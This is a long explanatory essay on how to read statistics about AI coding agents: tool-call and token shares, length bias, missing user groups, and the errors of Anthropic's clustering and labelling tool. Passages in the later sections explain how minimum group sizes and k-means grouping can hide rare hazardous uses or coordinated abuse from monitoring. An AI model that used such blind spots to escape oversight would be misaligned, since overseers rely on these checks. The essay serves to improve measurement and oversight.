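| Tool calls | 142,388 | 290,122 | 33% |

These developers ran most of their sessions in Claude Code, but Codex made two-thirds of the tool calls. A Codex session averaged 183 tool calls, and a Claude Code session averaged 53. Part of the gap comes from a Codex tool that mostly waits for an earlier command to finish or interrupts it. This tool accounted for about a quarter of the Codex tool calls that could be timed, and each call to it counts the same as an edit to a file.

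Any share of tokens, such as OpenRouter's 58% for programming, depends on whether the count includes what the model reads as well as what it writes. In these logs, the models wrote 187 million tokens but read 54.9 billion, nearly 300 times as many, because each call to the model includes the conversation so far. If every step adds the same amount of text, the model reads about four times as much in a session with twice as many steps.

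Token counts also give more weight to some kinds of output than to others. In the work conversations that Anthropic analysed for its June Economic Index, building an app typically took at least 15 times as many tokens as producing an explanation. If the two kinds of conversation were equally common, building apps would account for over 90% of their combined tokens.

### Average and pooled shares

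Johnston and colleagues give two figures for how much people in organizational accounts have moved their AI use from ChatGPT to Codex. Both are shares of output tokens.

| Group | Codex's share for the average user | Codex's share of the group's total |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 26.8% | 88.3% |
| Legal staff | 1.9% | 17.6% |

Suppose that in a department of 100 people, 97 generate 100 tokens each in a chatbot and three generate 700 tokens each in an agent. The agent's average share is the mean of each person's own share, which is 0% for 97 people and 100% for three, so it is 3%. Its pooled share is its fraction of all tokens, 2,100 of 11,800, or about 18%. The pooled share is higher because it weights each person by the number of tokens they generate.

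Real legal departments look much like this one. Most of their members don't use Codex, and the few who use it generate far more tokens than their colleagues. If nobody used both products, the published figures would imply that legal staff on Codex generate about 11 times as many tokens as those on ChatGPT. For engineers, the ratio would be about 21.

The average share better shows how far agents have spread among lawyers, while the pooled share better shows how much of the lawyers' AI output comes from agents. One person can also change the pooled share. If one of the three agent users in the example doubled their output, the pooled share would rise from 18% to 22%, while the average would stay at 3%.

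Readers have to check how each share was calculated, because the method can change within a single paper. Johnston and colleagues average over users when they compare the task mix of the three account types but pool tokens when they compare job titles, so a difference between those two charts could come from the method of calculation. The wording can also be ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues write that agents produced 55.3% of all committed lines "on average", which could mean the pooled share of lines or the average share across sessions.

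### Samples of tool calls favour long jobs

Anthropic sampled nearly a million individual tool calls from its API. A session's chance of supplying a randomly chosen call is its share of all tool calls, so a session with 50 calls is 50 times as likely to supply it as a session with one. Statisticians call this length bias.

For any kind of work, it follows that:

share of tool calls = share of sessions × (average calls per session for that work ÷ average calls per session overall)

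Weighting each sampled call by 1/*kᵢ* corrects for session length. The session with 50 calls still has 50 chances to enter the sample, but each call now counts as a fiftieth, so the session counts once in total.

Software engineering was found to make up nearly half of tool calls, but correcting for session length could give it a very different share of sessions. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sampled calls come from software work, and every software session has 50 calls while every other session has ten. Weighting each call by one divided by the number of calls in its session gives a total of 10 for software and 50 for everything else, so software would be 17% of sessions. If all sessions were equally long, it would be 50%.

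Session lengths vary widely. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median session had 25 tool calls, the average was 101, and the 99th percentile was 1,438. The published percentiles imply that the shorter half of the sessions made at most 8% of the calls, while the longest 1% made at least 14%. The logs cover only 43 developers, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere, but any sample of calls from such logs would include few from short sessions.

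The bias affects who appears in a sample as well as what they do. In Claude Code, Anthropic found 12 actions per expert prompt and five per novice prompt. At those rates, if both groups sent equal numbers of prompts, experts would account for about 71% of the actions.

Anthropic acknowledges the bias but can't correct for it, because it can't reliably link API requests into sessions. A request usually includes the earlier part of the conversation, which can show how many calls came before it but not how many will follow.

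Anthropic might be able to count each session about once by counting only calls with no earlier tool call in their history. This would fail when a customer's software shortens the history or starts a subagent with a blank one. Anthropic could also report the share of customers doing each kind of work, since it already checks how many customers each cluster contains. But a customer testing one agent would then count as much as a customer running thousands.

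The uncorrected share is still correct as a measure of activity. Someone who has to monitor every action an agent takes needs to know what most actions are, and half of them are in software.

### When one job becomes many records

The API data in the Economic Index have a related problem because their unit is a single request. Anthropic explains in the March edition that Claude Code splits coding work into small API calls, which the Index labels as separate tasks.

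In the earlier example of the monthly report, the agent made six tool calls in the first turn and two in the second. Claude Code has to send the result of each call back to the model before the model can continue. If the model made one tool call at a time, the repair would take ten requests, seven in the first turn and three in the second. If the developer had pasted the code into Claude.ai instead, the whole exchange would be one record. Sessions in the logs from Zhu and colleagues were much longer, averaging about 84 requests to the model.

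Splitting a job into several records makes coding look like a larger part of API use. If one in ten API jobs were like this repair, with ten records, and the other nine each took a single request, coding would make up 10% of jobs but 53% of records (10 of 19).

It also spreads each job over several categories. Claude might label the requests that read the files as one task, those that run the tests as another, and those that change the code as a third. This can hide a change in the mix of work. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coding's share of API traffic grew, but the share made up by the ten most common tasks stayed roughly the same. On Claude.ai, the top ten fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, partly because coding was moving to the API. A reader who looked only at the top-ten figures could conclude that people were using Claude for a wider range of work, when some of the same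 work had moved to a product that records it differently.

The company that keeps the records can also change what it counts as a session. Richards and colleagues found 54,299 sessions of GitHub's cloud agents between November 24 and December 8, 2025, of which 35,080 were requests for a code review. Code-review sessions are rare outside that period, although GitHub still offers the reviews. The researchers suggest that GitHub recorded review requests as agent sessions only briefly. If so, the count rose from about 1,300 sessions a day to 3,600 without any change in what developers were doing.

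### "At least one" figures

Many published figures, including the Codex task lengths, give the share of users who did something at least once in a period. Such a figure can rise just because people use the product more, and a short calculation shows how far.

Suppose that a share *p* of all requests is very long. The chance that a given request is not very long is 1 − *p*. If requests are independent, the chance that none of a user's *n* requests is very long is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is:

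1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each request has a 0.4% chance (*p*) of being very long, a user who sends five requests a month has about a 2% chance of sending at least one very long request that month. A user who sends 74 has about a 26% chance, even though each of their requests is no more likely to be very long.

Those results are almost the same as the Codex figures. In December, 2.1% of sampled users sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more, and in May 25.6% did. The numbers five and 74 are invented, but Johnston and colleagues don't report how many requests each user sent, so the rise alone can't rule out a similar increase in requests per user.

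In May, 70.2% of users sent hour-long requests. The earlier comparison with these requests counts against this explanation only if all users are alike. If 30% of users never sent an hour-long request, the share who did could not pass 70%, and a 15-fold increase in requests from everyone else would fit both sets of figures quite well.

Even so, such an increase is hard to believe. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold over roughly the same months, so total requests would have had to grow about 75-fold. Part of the trend therefore probably reflects bigger requests. Comparing the share of requests above each threshold in December and in May would show whether it does, but the paper gives these shares only for May, broken down by the request's position in the thread.

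By the same formula, the shares for February and March are probably too low. The data cover only part of each month, which gives each user fewer chances to send a long request.

The use of skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for Codex, raises the same issue. In the week before June 11, 96.2% of OpenAI staff on Codex used at least one skill, but only 50.9% of their conversations about collaboration, such as drafting messages and arranging meetings, involved one. Both figures can be true because someone with a 50% chance of using a skill in each conversation has a 97% chance of using one at least once in five conversations. Among all Codex users, inside and outside OpenAI, the share who used a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11, and some of that rise could come from people using Codex more often.

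A small risk per action can also become a large risk per job. Anthropic judged 0.8% of API tool calls irreversible. If these calls were spread randomly across sessions of ten calls each, about 8% of sessions would contain at least one. With 50 calls per session, about 33% would. If the irreversible calls were concentrated in a few sessions, the share could be much lower. No one can tell which is closer to the truth without session records. A business deciding whether to hand over a whole job should still care about the figure per session.

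### Typical and extreme cases

Claude Code's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and one turn in a thousand lasts most of an hour. Neither figure shows where most of the agent's working time goes. For that, it helps to have the average as well, which Zhu and colleagues provide for their own logs:

| Measure | Median | Average | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a turn | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 43.9 minutes |
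| Cost of a session | $0.61 | $9.70 | $178 |

The average turn is nearly seven times as long as the median because a few turns are very long. The longest 1% account for at least a tenth of all running time, and the shorter half for at most 7%. A manager who multiplied the median cost by 100 would budget $61 for 100 sessions like these, but they would cost about $970 on average.

Extreme percentiles show what the most ambitious users are trying, but they are based on few cases. The logs contain about 39,000 turns, so only about 39 of them lie above the 99.9th percentile, and two or three developers could have produced them all. Chance has less effect on figures from companies with millions of turns, but the longest turns can still come from an unusual group of people.

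The longest turns may also contribute less to the total than they seem to. Jellyfish Research found that turns above the 99.9th percentile in length led to an average of 0.404 commits, about 20 times the 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile. But in every thousand turns, the 900 shortest would produce 18 commits and the single longest about 0.4, so the longest 0.1% of turns account for about 2% of commits at most.

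A percentile also depends on what is ranked. The Claude Code figure ranks turns, while OpenAI's 99th percentile for Codex running time ranks people by their daily totals. An event that is rare among turns may be fairly common among people. If one turn in a thousand runs past 45 minutes and turns are independent, someone who starts 700 turns has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one.

Measuring growth in hours rather than percentages can also make the heaviest users appear to be pulling away from the rest. Among OpenAI's staff, the heaviest Codex users added the most hours of daily running time, but Johnston and colleagues report that lower percentiles grew faster in proportion.

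### Which unit suits which question

| Question | Most useful figure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How many people have tried agents? | Share of users | One attempt counts as much as daily use |
| How far have agents replaced chat for the people in a group? | Average of each user's share | A few heavy users may generate most of the output |
| How much computing do agents use? | Pooled tokens or cost | Whether tokens include what the model reads |
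| What jobs do people delegate? | Share of sessions | "Session" may mean a single turn |
| What actions must a monitoring system handle? | Share of tool calls | Long jobs dominate |
| How often does a job include a risky action? | Share of sessions with at least one | Longer sessions have more chances |
| Are people delegating bigger tasks? | Share of requests above a fixed size, by month | The share of users with at least one also rises with volume |
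| How long does an agent usually work alone? | Median turn | It says little about total running time |
| How far do the most ambitious users go? | 99th or 99.9th percentile of turns | Few cases, some of them mostly waiting |

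## Which users and uses are missing?

Choosing the right unit does not help with people whose records never enter the sample. The clearest case is the sample of Claude Code conversations that Anthropic drew for METR as part of its trial of outside research. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the sample contained roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, all from people on individual plans (Free, Pro and Max) who had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It included no Team, Enterprise or API customers.

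METR wants to estimate how much time coding agents save, but its data can't include a programmer at a bank that pays for Claude Enterprise, or a freelancer who pays for Max but doesn't allow training on their conversations. The data covers 250,000 conversations, so random sampling error is a much smaller problem than these missing users.

Most other studies have at least one of the same gaps:

| Who or what is missing | Figures affected |
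|---|---|
| People who did not allow training use | METR's Claude Code sample, Codex task lengths, the ChatGPT study, the Comet study |
| Business customers | The same four, and most of the Economic Index survey |
| Customers of cloud resellers | API data in the Economic Index, and probably both Claude Code studies |
| Customers whose contracts bar retention | Any study of prompts that Anthropic has stored |
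| Headless runs | Both Claude Code studies, Codex running times |
| Claude Code in other companies' editors | The coding expertise study |
| Models on the user's own machine | Every study of a developer's records |
| Other developers' users | Every study of one company's products |
| Countries where the product is not on offer | Every study of one company's products |

### Opting in and opting out

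If a company uses people's data only after they opt in, its sample leaves out everyone who never touches the setting. An opt-out sample includes those people, because the company uses their data until they object.

Anthropic's rule for consumers falls between opt-in and opt-out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) said that new users would choose during sign-up whether to allow their data to be used for model training, and that existing users would choose in a pop-up window. After October 8, 2025, existing users had to make a selection to keep using Claude. heise online's *Opt-out required* described the same change as one that users could object to. The people who "opted in" to METR's sample probably include some who clicked through the pop-up without reading it, just to close it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* still presents the setting as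 a choice, and the setting covers coding sessions from consumer accounts as well as chats.

OpenAI's researchers describe consent to training as both opt-out and opt-in. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out, which implies that OpenAI used people's ChatGPT messages for training unless they objected. Johnston and colleagues took their Codex task-length sample from people who had "opted to allow" training. If both phrases refer to the same setting, the Codex sample also includes people who never changed it.

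Anthropic keeps consumers' data for five years if they allow it to be used for training and for 30 days if they refuse, according to *Data usage*, a page in the Claude Code documentation. A study of last week's sessions could include both groups, if the company's rules allowed it. A study that looks back seven months, as the coding expertise study does, could include transcripts from people who refused only if Anthropic had labelled those transcripts within 30 days.

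The setting can also exclude only part of a person's work. Consumers can change it at any time, so a developer might turn it off while working on a client's code and back on for a weekend project. The sample would then include the developer but not the client's work.

How much refusals bias a study depends on why people refuse. In METR's (2026) experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers, a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI during the study. They were probably among those who gained most from AI, and METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was likely too low. METR also believes that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 changed who took part.

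METR could work out the likely direction of that error because developers had given their reasons. People who refuse training give no reason. They may be professionals with confidential code, who would tend to give agents larger tasks, or cautious people who use agents little. None of the studies in the table compares them with the people who agree, so even the direction of the error is unknown.

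### How large the error can be

Let *f* be the fraction of users whom a sample can reach. The rate among all users is *f* times the rate among the included users plus (1 − *f*) times the rate among the excluded ones. Subtracting this from the rate among the included users gives the bias:

bias = (1 − *f*) × (rate among included − rate among excluded)

The bias is zero if nobody is missing or if the missing people behave like the rest. It does not depend on the number of records.

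In May, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users sent at least one eight-hour request. Johnston and colleagues don't report what share of individual users had allowed training. If it were 60%, for example, the users who had allowed training and sent such a request would make up about 15% of all individual users (60% of 25.6%). The other 40% of users could add between 0 and 40 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 55%. The range would be just as wide if OpenAI had analysed every account that allowed training instead of 0.1% of them.

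Missing users can be a bigger problem for averages than for shares, which can't exceed 100%. There is no fixed limit on how many hours an agent can save, so without some assumption about the missing users, METR can't put an upper limit on the average time saved among all Claude Code users.

In 2018, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that expresses the same error in terms of a correlation:

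error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between the thing measured and whether a person is in the data (1 if they are, 0 if they aren't). The last term, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the thing measured, which is a measure of how much people differ on it. For a yes-or-no question to which a share *p* of the population would answer yes, *σ* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

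The two formulas agree. If inclusion is coded as 1 or 0, the correlation equals the gap between the included and excluded rates, multiplied by √(*f*(1 − *f*)) and divided by *σ*. Substituting this into Meng's identity gives (1 − *f*) times the gap.

Meng's version shows how small a correlation can spoil a very large dataset. Suppose a company can reach 60% of its users and analyses all of them, and the true share is about 25%, which makes *σ* about 0.43. A correlation of 0.05, which would look negligible in most studies, then produces an error of about 1.8 percentage points. This corresponds to a gap of 4.4 points between the included and excluded users.

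A simple random sample of about 600 people has a typical error of the same size. In general, the data are as accurate as a random sample of *f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²) people, which here is 1.5 / 0.0025, or 600. With a fixed correlation, data on 60 million people out of 100 million are no more accurate than data on 600,000 out of a million.

### Narrowing the range

The share would be 15% if nobody who refused training sent Codex a day's work, and 55% if all of them did. Neither is believable, but ruling them out requires an assumption about how much these people differ from other users. Comparisons between account types give a rough idea of how large such differences can be. In the week before June 11, 25.7% of individual Codex users and 30.4% of organizational ones used at least one skill, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. The gap in the share who never ran tasks in parallel was 3.5 points.

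If the people who refused differ from the people who agreed by about as much, the range becomes much narrower:

| Largest gap allowed, in either direction | Range for the true share |
|---|---|
| No limit | 15–55% |
| 47 points | 15–44% |
| 10 points | 22–30% |
| 5 points | 24–28% |

The 47-point gap is the difference between organizational and individual users in Codex's share of output tokens. The smaller gaps are probably a better guide, because they compare people who already use Codex, as the task-length figure does, and count users rather than tokens. But working at a company is different from objecting to training, so a small gap between account types does not guarantee a small gap between people who allow training and people who don't.

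OpenAI could replace this assumption with a measurement. Johnston and colleagues mention training permission only for the task-length sample, and counting skills or parallel tasks doesn't require a model to read conversations. OpenAI could therefore publish both counts separately for people who allow training and people who don't. Similar counts would make a 5-point limit much easier to defend, though they wouldn't prove that the two groups send requests of the same size. Anthropic could make the same comparison for METR's sample, using the number of turns or actions per session.

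The range also depends on the population being described. The calculation above concerns individual Codex users. METR's sample covers only Claude Code users who had consumer plans and allowed training. If half of all Claude Code users had consumer plans and 60% of those allowed training (again, hypothetical figures), *f* would be only 30%. A rate of 25.6% in such a sample would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 8% to 78% among all Claude Code users.

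This bias affects METR's main comparison less than it might seem. Anthropic chose a period spanning a model release so that METR could compare use before and after it. If *f* and the gap between included and excluded users stay the same, the bias is equal before and after the release and cancels out of the difference. Anthropic reports METR's preliminary finding that newer models save users significantly more time. That finding could hold for consumers even if the estimated amount of time saved is wrong for everyone else.

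The bias would not cancel if the release changed who used Claude Code or affected the missing users differently from the users counted. A new model might bring back lapsed subscribers within days, while a company might test it for weeks before letting staff switch.

### Business customers and cloud resellers

Limiting a sample to people who allow training removes nearly all business use, even if the researchers don't intend this. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic does not train on prompts or code sent to Claude Code unless the customer chooses to provide them, for example by joining its Development Partner Program. An administrator can join for a whole organization, so any business sessions left in a sample would reflect the administrator's choice, not the developer's.

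The Economic Index's API data include business use of Claude, but only through Anthropic's own API, not through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Companies that already keep their data and software with Amazon or Google have a reason to buy Claude there too, so the API data may under-represent large, established firms.

The reseller gap probably extends to the Claude Code studies. Anthropic describes its figures on turn length and auto-approve as covering all interactive Claude Code use. But when Claude Code runs through Bedrock, Vertex AI or Microsoft's Foundry, it does not send usage metrics to Anthropic unless the customer turns them on. The exception is some platforms that manage the connection themselves, where newer versions of Claude Code send metrics unless the customer turns them off.

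Anthropic can still receive two kinds of information from these customers. Claude Code may ask users to rate the session, whichever provider they use, and it sends Anthropic a site's name for a safety check before opening a web page. Anthropic can therefore learn that a Bedrock customer was pleased with a session but have no record of what the session was for.

### Customers whose contracts bar retention

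Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not store their prompts and responses after the API returns its answer, according to the company's *API and data retention*. A later study of stored records can't include them. The agreement can cover Anthropic's main API and Claude Code when used with a commercial API key or an Enterprise plan. It doesn't cover consumer products or Claude Managed Agents, a service that has to store each agent's state. A company with such an agreement could therefore leave records of its managed agents but not of its other agents.

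Organizations that ask for zero retention probably handle more sensitive material than most, such as medical records or unreleased products. Leaving them out could bias the figures on safeguards in either direction. Anthropic's February study found that 80% of API tool calls appeared to have at least one safeguard. Suppose customers with zero retention make a fifth of all calls and the study missed those calls. If 95% of them had a safeguard, the true figure would be 83%. If these customers mostly ran unattended pipelines and only 60% of their calls had a safeguard, it would be 76%.

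Those errors are fairly small because the missing share is small. The same gap could matter much more for the rare, high-stakes actions that safeguard designers worry about most, because a few hospitals or banks could account for most of those actions.

### Headless runs and other editors

Besides headless runs, the coding expertise study leaves out Claude Code in other companies' editors and in software development kits, which programmers use to build the agent into their own products. Anthropic says it left these out because much of this use is automatic and because, even when a person is present, the company can't follow the session from start to finish. It calls the excluded non-interactive use "a substantial share of activity" but gives no number.

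For some measures, the missing value is easy to guess. A headless run has no user in the conversation, so its interruption rate should be close to zero. If 30% of turns were headless and users interrupted 5% of the rest, the rate across all turns would be 3.5%. For this measure, *f* is the only unknown, and Anthropic could publish it.

Success rates are harder to correct because headless runs could succeed more or less often than interactive ones. A company might run the same check on its code every night with a prompt it has tested for weeks, and those runs would usually succeed. But the check might also have been failing for months without anyone reading the output.

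The February study excludes these runs from its Claude Code data, but its API data may still include them. A headless agent that uses Anthropic's public API makes tool calls like any other agent, and Anthropic's random sample could include some of those calls. The study's findings on what agents do may therefore cover headless work, but its findings on how long agents run and how often people stop them do not.

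Codex's published running times also exclude scripted jobs, however many a user runs. They count the active time in conversations that people start by hand, so they are useful for studying how people delegate, but not for estimating how much work agents do without people.

### Models on the user's own machine

Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weights model and connect it to an agent. If the agent uses only local files and programs, no model developer, cloud reseller or router receives a request. None of the usage studies measures how common this is.

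Other methods can detect some of this use. Researchers can survey people about which models they run, and an agent can sign its changes to public code whether its model runs in a data centre or on a laptop. But public code mostly reveals programming uses, and the people with the strongest reason to keep a model on their own machine are unlikely to publish what they do with it.

A lawyer may run a model locally to keep a client's papers in the office, a hobbyist to avoid a monthly bill, and a criminal to have a model that no company can cut off. The ChatGPT study excludes banned accounts, and an agent study that did the same would also leave out some misuse. A low rate of harmful actions in a developer's records is therefore evidence about that developer's remaining customers, not about everyone who uses agents.

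### Other developers and other countries

In the February study, Anthropic warns that agents on other developers' models may differ in how widely people adopt them and how risky their actions are. To use the bias formula to turn a figure for Claude into one for all agents, a reader would need Claude's share of agent use and some idea of how the rest differs. The difference could be large, as the comparison of coding agents with Perplexity's browser agent showed.

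Adding another company's figures helps only if both companies measure the same thing. Anthropic reports the share of tool calls with a safeguard, while OpenAI reports the share of users who run several tasks at once, so neither share can be calculated for the two companies combined.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its products in mainland China, so their figures are weak evidence of how people use agents there. There is some evidence that the mix of countries matters. Respondents to the Economic Index survey estimated the share of their work that AI could already do, and estimates from high-income countries were about 10 percentage points lower than those from elsewhere. Anthropic also cites its earlier finding that people in lower-income economies used Claude in more automated ways, even after adjusting for the kinds of task.

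These results come only from countries where Claude is available, so they can't show how people use AI elsewhere. A Chinese company choosing among local models, for example, faces different prices, rules and products, so a country's income alone would be a poor basis for estimating how people there use AI.

### Do the samples lean towards consumers or companies?

The answer depends on the study. METR's Claude Code sample and the Codex task lengths contain only personal plans, whereas Anthropic's API data come mostly from organizations and developers who build their own software. The best evidence on how the two kinds of user differ comes from the more detailed user labels in the Codex study:

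| Kind of user | Individual accounts | Organizational accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack engineer (works on all parts of an application) | 21% | 18% |
| Back-end engineer (works on servers and databases) | 5% | 10% |
| DevOps (keeps software systems running) | 5% | 11% |
| Product and project management | 4% | 7% |
| Education, including students and academics | 7% | 2% |

A sample of personal plans contains too many students and too few people who maintain servers to represent company use. Even if the average task is equally difficult in both groups, the consequences of failure may differ. A mistake in a company's live system can affect thousands of customers, whereas a student may lose only an evening to a mistake in a project.

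The Economic Index offers indirect evidence of a similar difference. In Claude Code, requests about back-end architecture, data storage and API faults fall most at weekends, while requests about games, automated trading and the design of AI agents rise most. Weekends are only a stand-in for personal projects, since people also work at weekends and do personal projects on weekdays. Anthropic also found less personal use in Claude Code than in chat. The gap between consumers and companies may therefore be smaller for coding agents than for chatbots.

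Company use may also be more repetitive than consumer use. According to iAfrica, the ten most common tasks in the January Economic Index made up nearly a quarter of consumer conversations and almost a third of enterprise API traffic. Some of that difference could arise because the API splits long jobs into separate records. But Johnston and colleagues found that organizational users were substantially more likely to use custom skills, which can hold a team's writing standards or the steps for a recurring report. A consumer sample would contain too little of this routine work and too few of the internal rules agents must follow when doing it.

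Permissions are harder to compare between consumer and business samples. People using their own plan and computer can usually decide whether to let an agent act without asking. An employer can restrict which files the agent reads and require a colleague to review its changes. Consumer samples therefore probably over-represent agents with broad access and one person watching, while business samples over-represent agents with narrow permissions and formal review. Business samples that include API traffic probably also contain more agents that run with nobody watching.

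The published figures do not test this directly. Anthropic's auto-approve rates do not separate personal from business plans, and its safeguard figure covers API calls, with no equivalent for consumer products. Comparing the 80% with the auto-approve rates would not help, since a user can auto-approve every action in a session where the agent has no access to anything important. Anthropic could learn a lot by splitting the auto-approve rate by plan and comparing users with similar experience.

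## What do privacy filters and automated labels distort, and can outsiders check?

A sampled record can still be left out of the published results or appear under a misleading label. Much of Anthropic's research on how people use Claude relies on Anthropic Insights, which gives researchers group descriptions and counts but never the conversations. Anthropic says this also applies to its own employees when they use the tool for research. This protects users, but a researcher who doubts a label can't check it against the conversation.

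### How Anthropic Insights works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool under its former name. A run has six steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers a set of questions about it. Some questions have fixed answers or a numerical scale. Others are open, such as "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?", and Claude answers them in a sentence or two, leaving out names and other private details.
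2. Another model converts each open answer into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into *k* groups. It places *k* centre points, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.
4. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to pass on their own.
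5. Claude names and describes each remaining group after reading 50 random answers from it and 50 similar answers from outside it.
6. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

For the repair of the monthly report, Claude might write that the user wanted to fix a date error in a reporting script, and that answer might go into a group called "Debug data-processing scripts". Fixed answers don't need grouping, so the tool only counts them.

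The filters appear to remove most private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found it in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the written answers and none of the final group descriptions.

In OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT and Codex, the researchers chose the main categories in advance. Fixed categories are easier to test against human labels, which Chatterji and colleagues did for ChatGPT. But a use nobody thought of ends up under "other" or in a category that hides it. Anthropic Insights can find uses that nobody listed, as long as enough people share them.

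### How rare uses disappear

Anthropic says the minimums prevent it from exposing topics that might be specific to individuals. It hasn't published the minimums for Anthropic Insights, but the January Economic Index left out tasks with fewer than 15 conversations.

Suppose six small water utilities let an agent adjust the chemicals in drinking water, and a sample of 250,000 conversations includes 40 of theirs. Suppose also that the tool drops any group with fewer than 15 conversations, the minimum in the Index, or fewer than 20 accounts, a hypothetical minimum. The tool would drop the utilities' conversations because they come from too few accounts. The published results would look the same if no utility had ever used an agent this way.

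A sample ten times as large would contain about 400 of these conversations, but they would still come from six accounts. This is a bigger problem for agents than for chat, because one business can run an agent thousands of times from a single account.

A larger sample does help reveal a use spread over many people. The smallest share likely to appear is roughly the minimum number of conversations divided by the sample size. With a minimum of 15 and a sample of 250,000, that is 0.006%, or about one conversation in 17,000. If people had 100 million conversations in the period, a use that came up in 5,000 of them would probably not appear in the results.

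The 40 conversations might not form their own group, because k-means puts every conversation into some group, however poorly it fits. In one study of 249,834 conversations, the tool sorted users' requests into 185 groups, an average of about 1,350 conversations per group. The conversations about water utilities might end up in a group about industrial equipment and make up 3% of it. When Anthropic's staff checked the groups by hand in 2024, about 3% of the conversations in each one did not clearly belong there, so a hazardous use of this size would look like ordinary sorting error.

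The group's name would probably not reveal the water treatment answers either. There is a 78% chance that Claude would see at least one of them among the 50 random answers it reads, but it is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the answers.

Tamkin and colleagues say the tool is not useful for finding rare but possibly very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of groups secret, because knowing it could help people work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how small a use can be and still get its own group.

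Anthropic's safety staff can see more because their runs skip the minimums and the final privacy check, and they can trace results to individual accounts. When Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, the staff ran the tool on a large sample of conversations in which it did so. Anthropic may therefore know about hazardous uses of agents that its public figures can't show.

Without naming any small group, a publisher could state what share of records it dropped. If the dropped groups made up 2% of tool calls, for instance, a use found only in those groups could account for at most 2% of calls. This figure would not reveal uses hidden inside larger groups.

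### Labels that overstate problems

In August 2026, Anthropic published guidance on how to read the tool's results, and much of it warns against taking them at face value.

If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one whether or not the conversation supports it. Anthropic imagines a study of users' attitudes to running in which Claude labels someone as disliking running because they asked for book recommendations. Similarly, a question such as "What did the agent do wrong?" would lead Claude to find a fault in every session, including the ones that went well. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations.

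Group names also lean towards the worst case. Under Claude's instructions for naming groups, names that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred", and Claude tends to point out problems anyway. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". This makes sense for a safety team, which would rather investigate a false alarm than miss an attack, but it makes the names a poor measure of how common or serious a problem is. A group called "Delete company data without permission" could consist mostly of sessions in which an agent deleted temporary files.

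Anthropic says that two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and that small changes in Claude's wording can split one behaviour across several groups. Each conversation also goes into only one group per question, though roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. This is probably a bigger problem for long agent sessions, because one session might fix a bug, update the instructions for users and release the new version. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended groups only to understand what each category contains.

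The tool's published accuracy figures are good but cover only some of its uses. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial chats about known topics, and it assigned 94% of them to the right topic. On a second set, about harmful or unethical topics, accuracy was 84%. Anthropic warns against citing these figures to support labels for a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, because the 2024 paper did not test such labels. A label for whether an agent acted recklessly would need its own test.

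In one test in the 2024 paper, Claude and Anthropic's staff each rated how concerning 200 conversations were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84. Claude therefore ranked the conversations much as the staff did. That is useful for deciding what to review first, but it doesn't show that Claude sets the threshold between harmless and harmful in the right place.

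Coding agents sometimes leave a record to check the label against. In its study of coding expertise, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with automatic records of whether any lines of code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code showed changes. This is reassuring because the automatic records don't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. But the comparison doesn't show how many sessions that changed code received some other label, and no automatic record shows whether an action was risky.

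### Correcting for labelling errors

Readers can correct a published rate if they know two things about the classifier. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it labels as such. Its false-positive rate is the share of all other cases that it labels by mistake. The observed rate combines the true cases it catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

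Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, Claude labeled 0.8% of API tool calls irreversible. If, hypothetically, it caught 90% of irreversible calls and mislabeled 0.5% of the others, the true rate would be (0.8% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or about 0.3%.

Out of a million tool calls, about 3,350 would really be irreversible. Claude would correctly flag about 3,020 of them and wrongly flag about 4,980 reversible ones, for the observed total of 8,000. More than six in ten flagged calls would be false alarms, even though Claude would label about 99.5% of the reversible calls correctly.

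The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate (hypothetical) | True rate if 0.8% is observed and sensitivity is 90% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89% |
| 0.1% | 0.78% |
| 0.5% | 0.34% |
| 0.7% | 0.11% |
| 0.8% | 0% |

The false-positive rate can't be above 0.8% for these data, because the estimate would then be negative. Sensitivity matters less here. Lowering it from 90% to 60% would raise the estimate in the third row from 0.34% to 0.50%.

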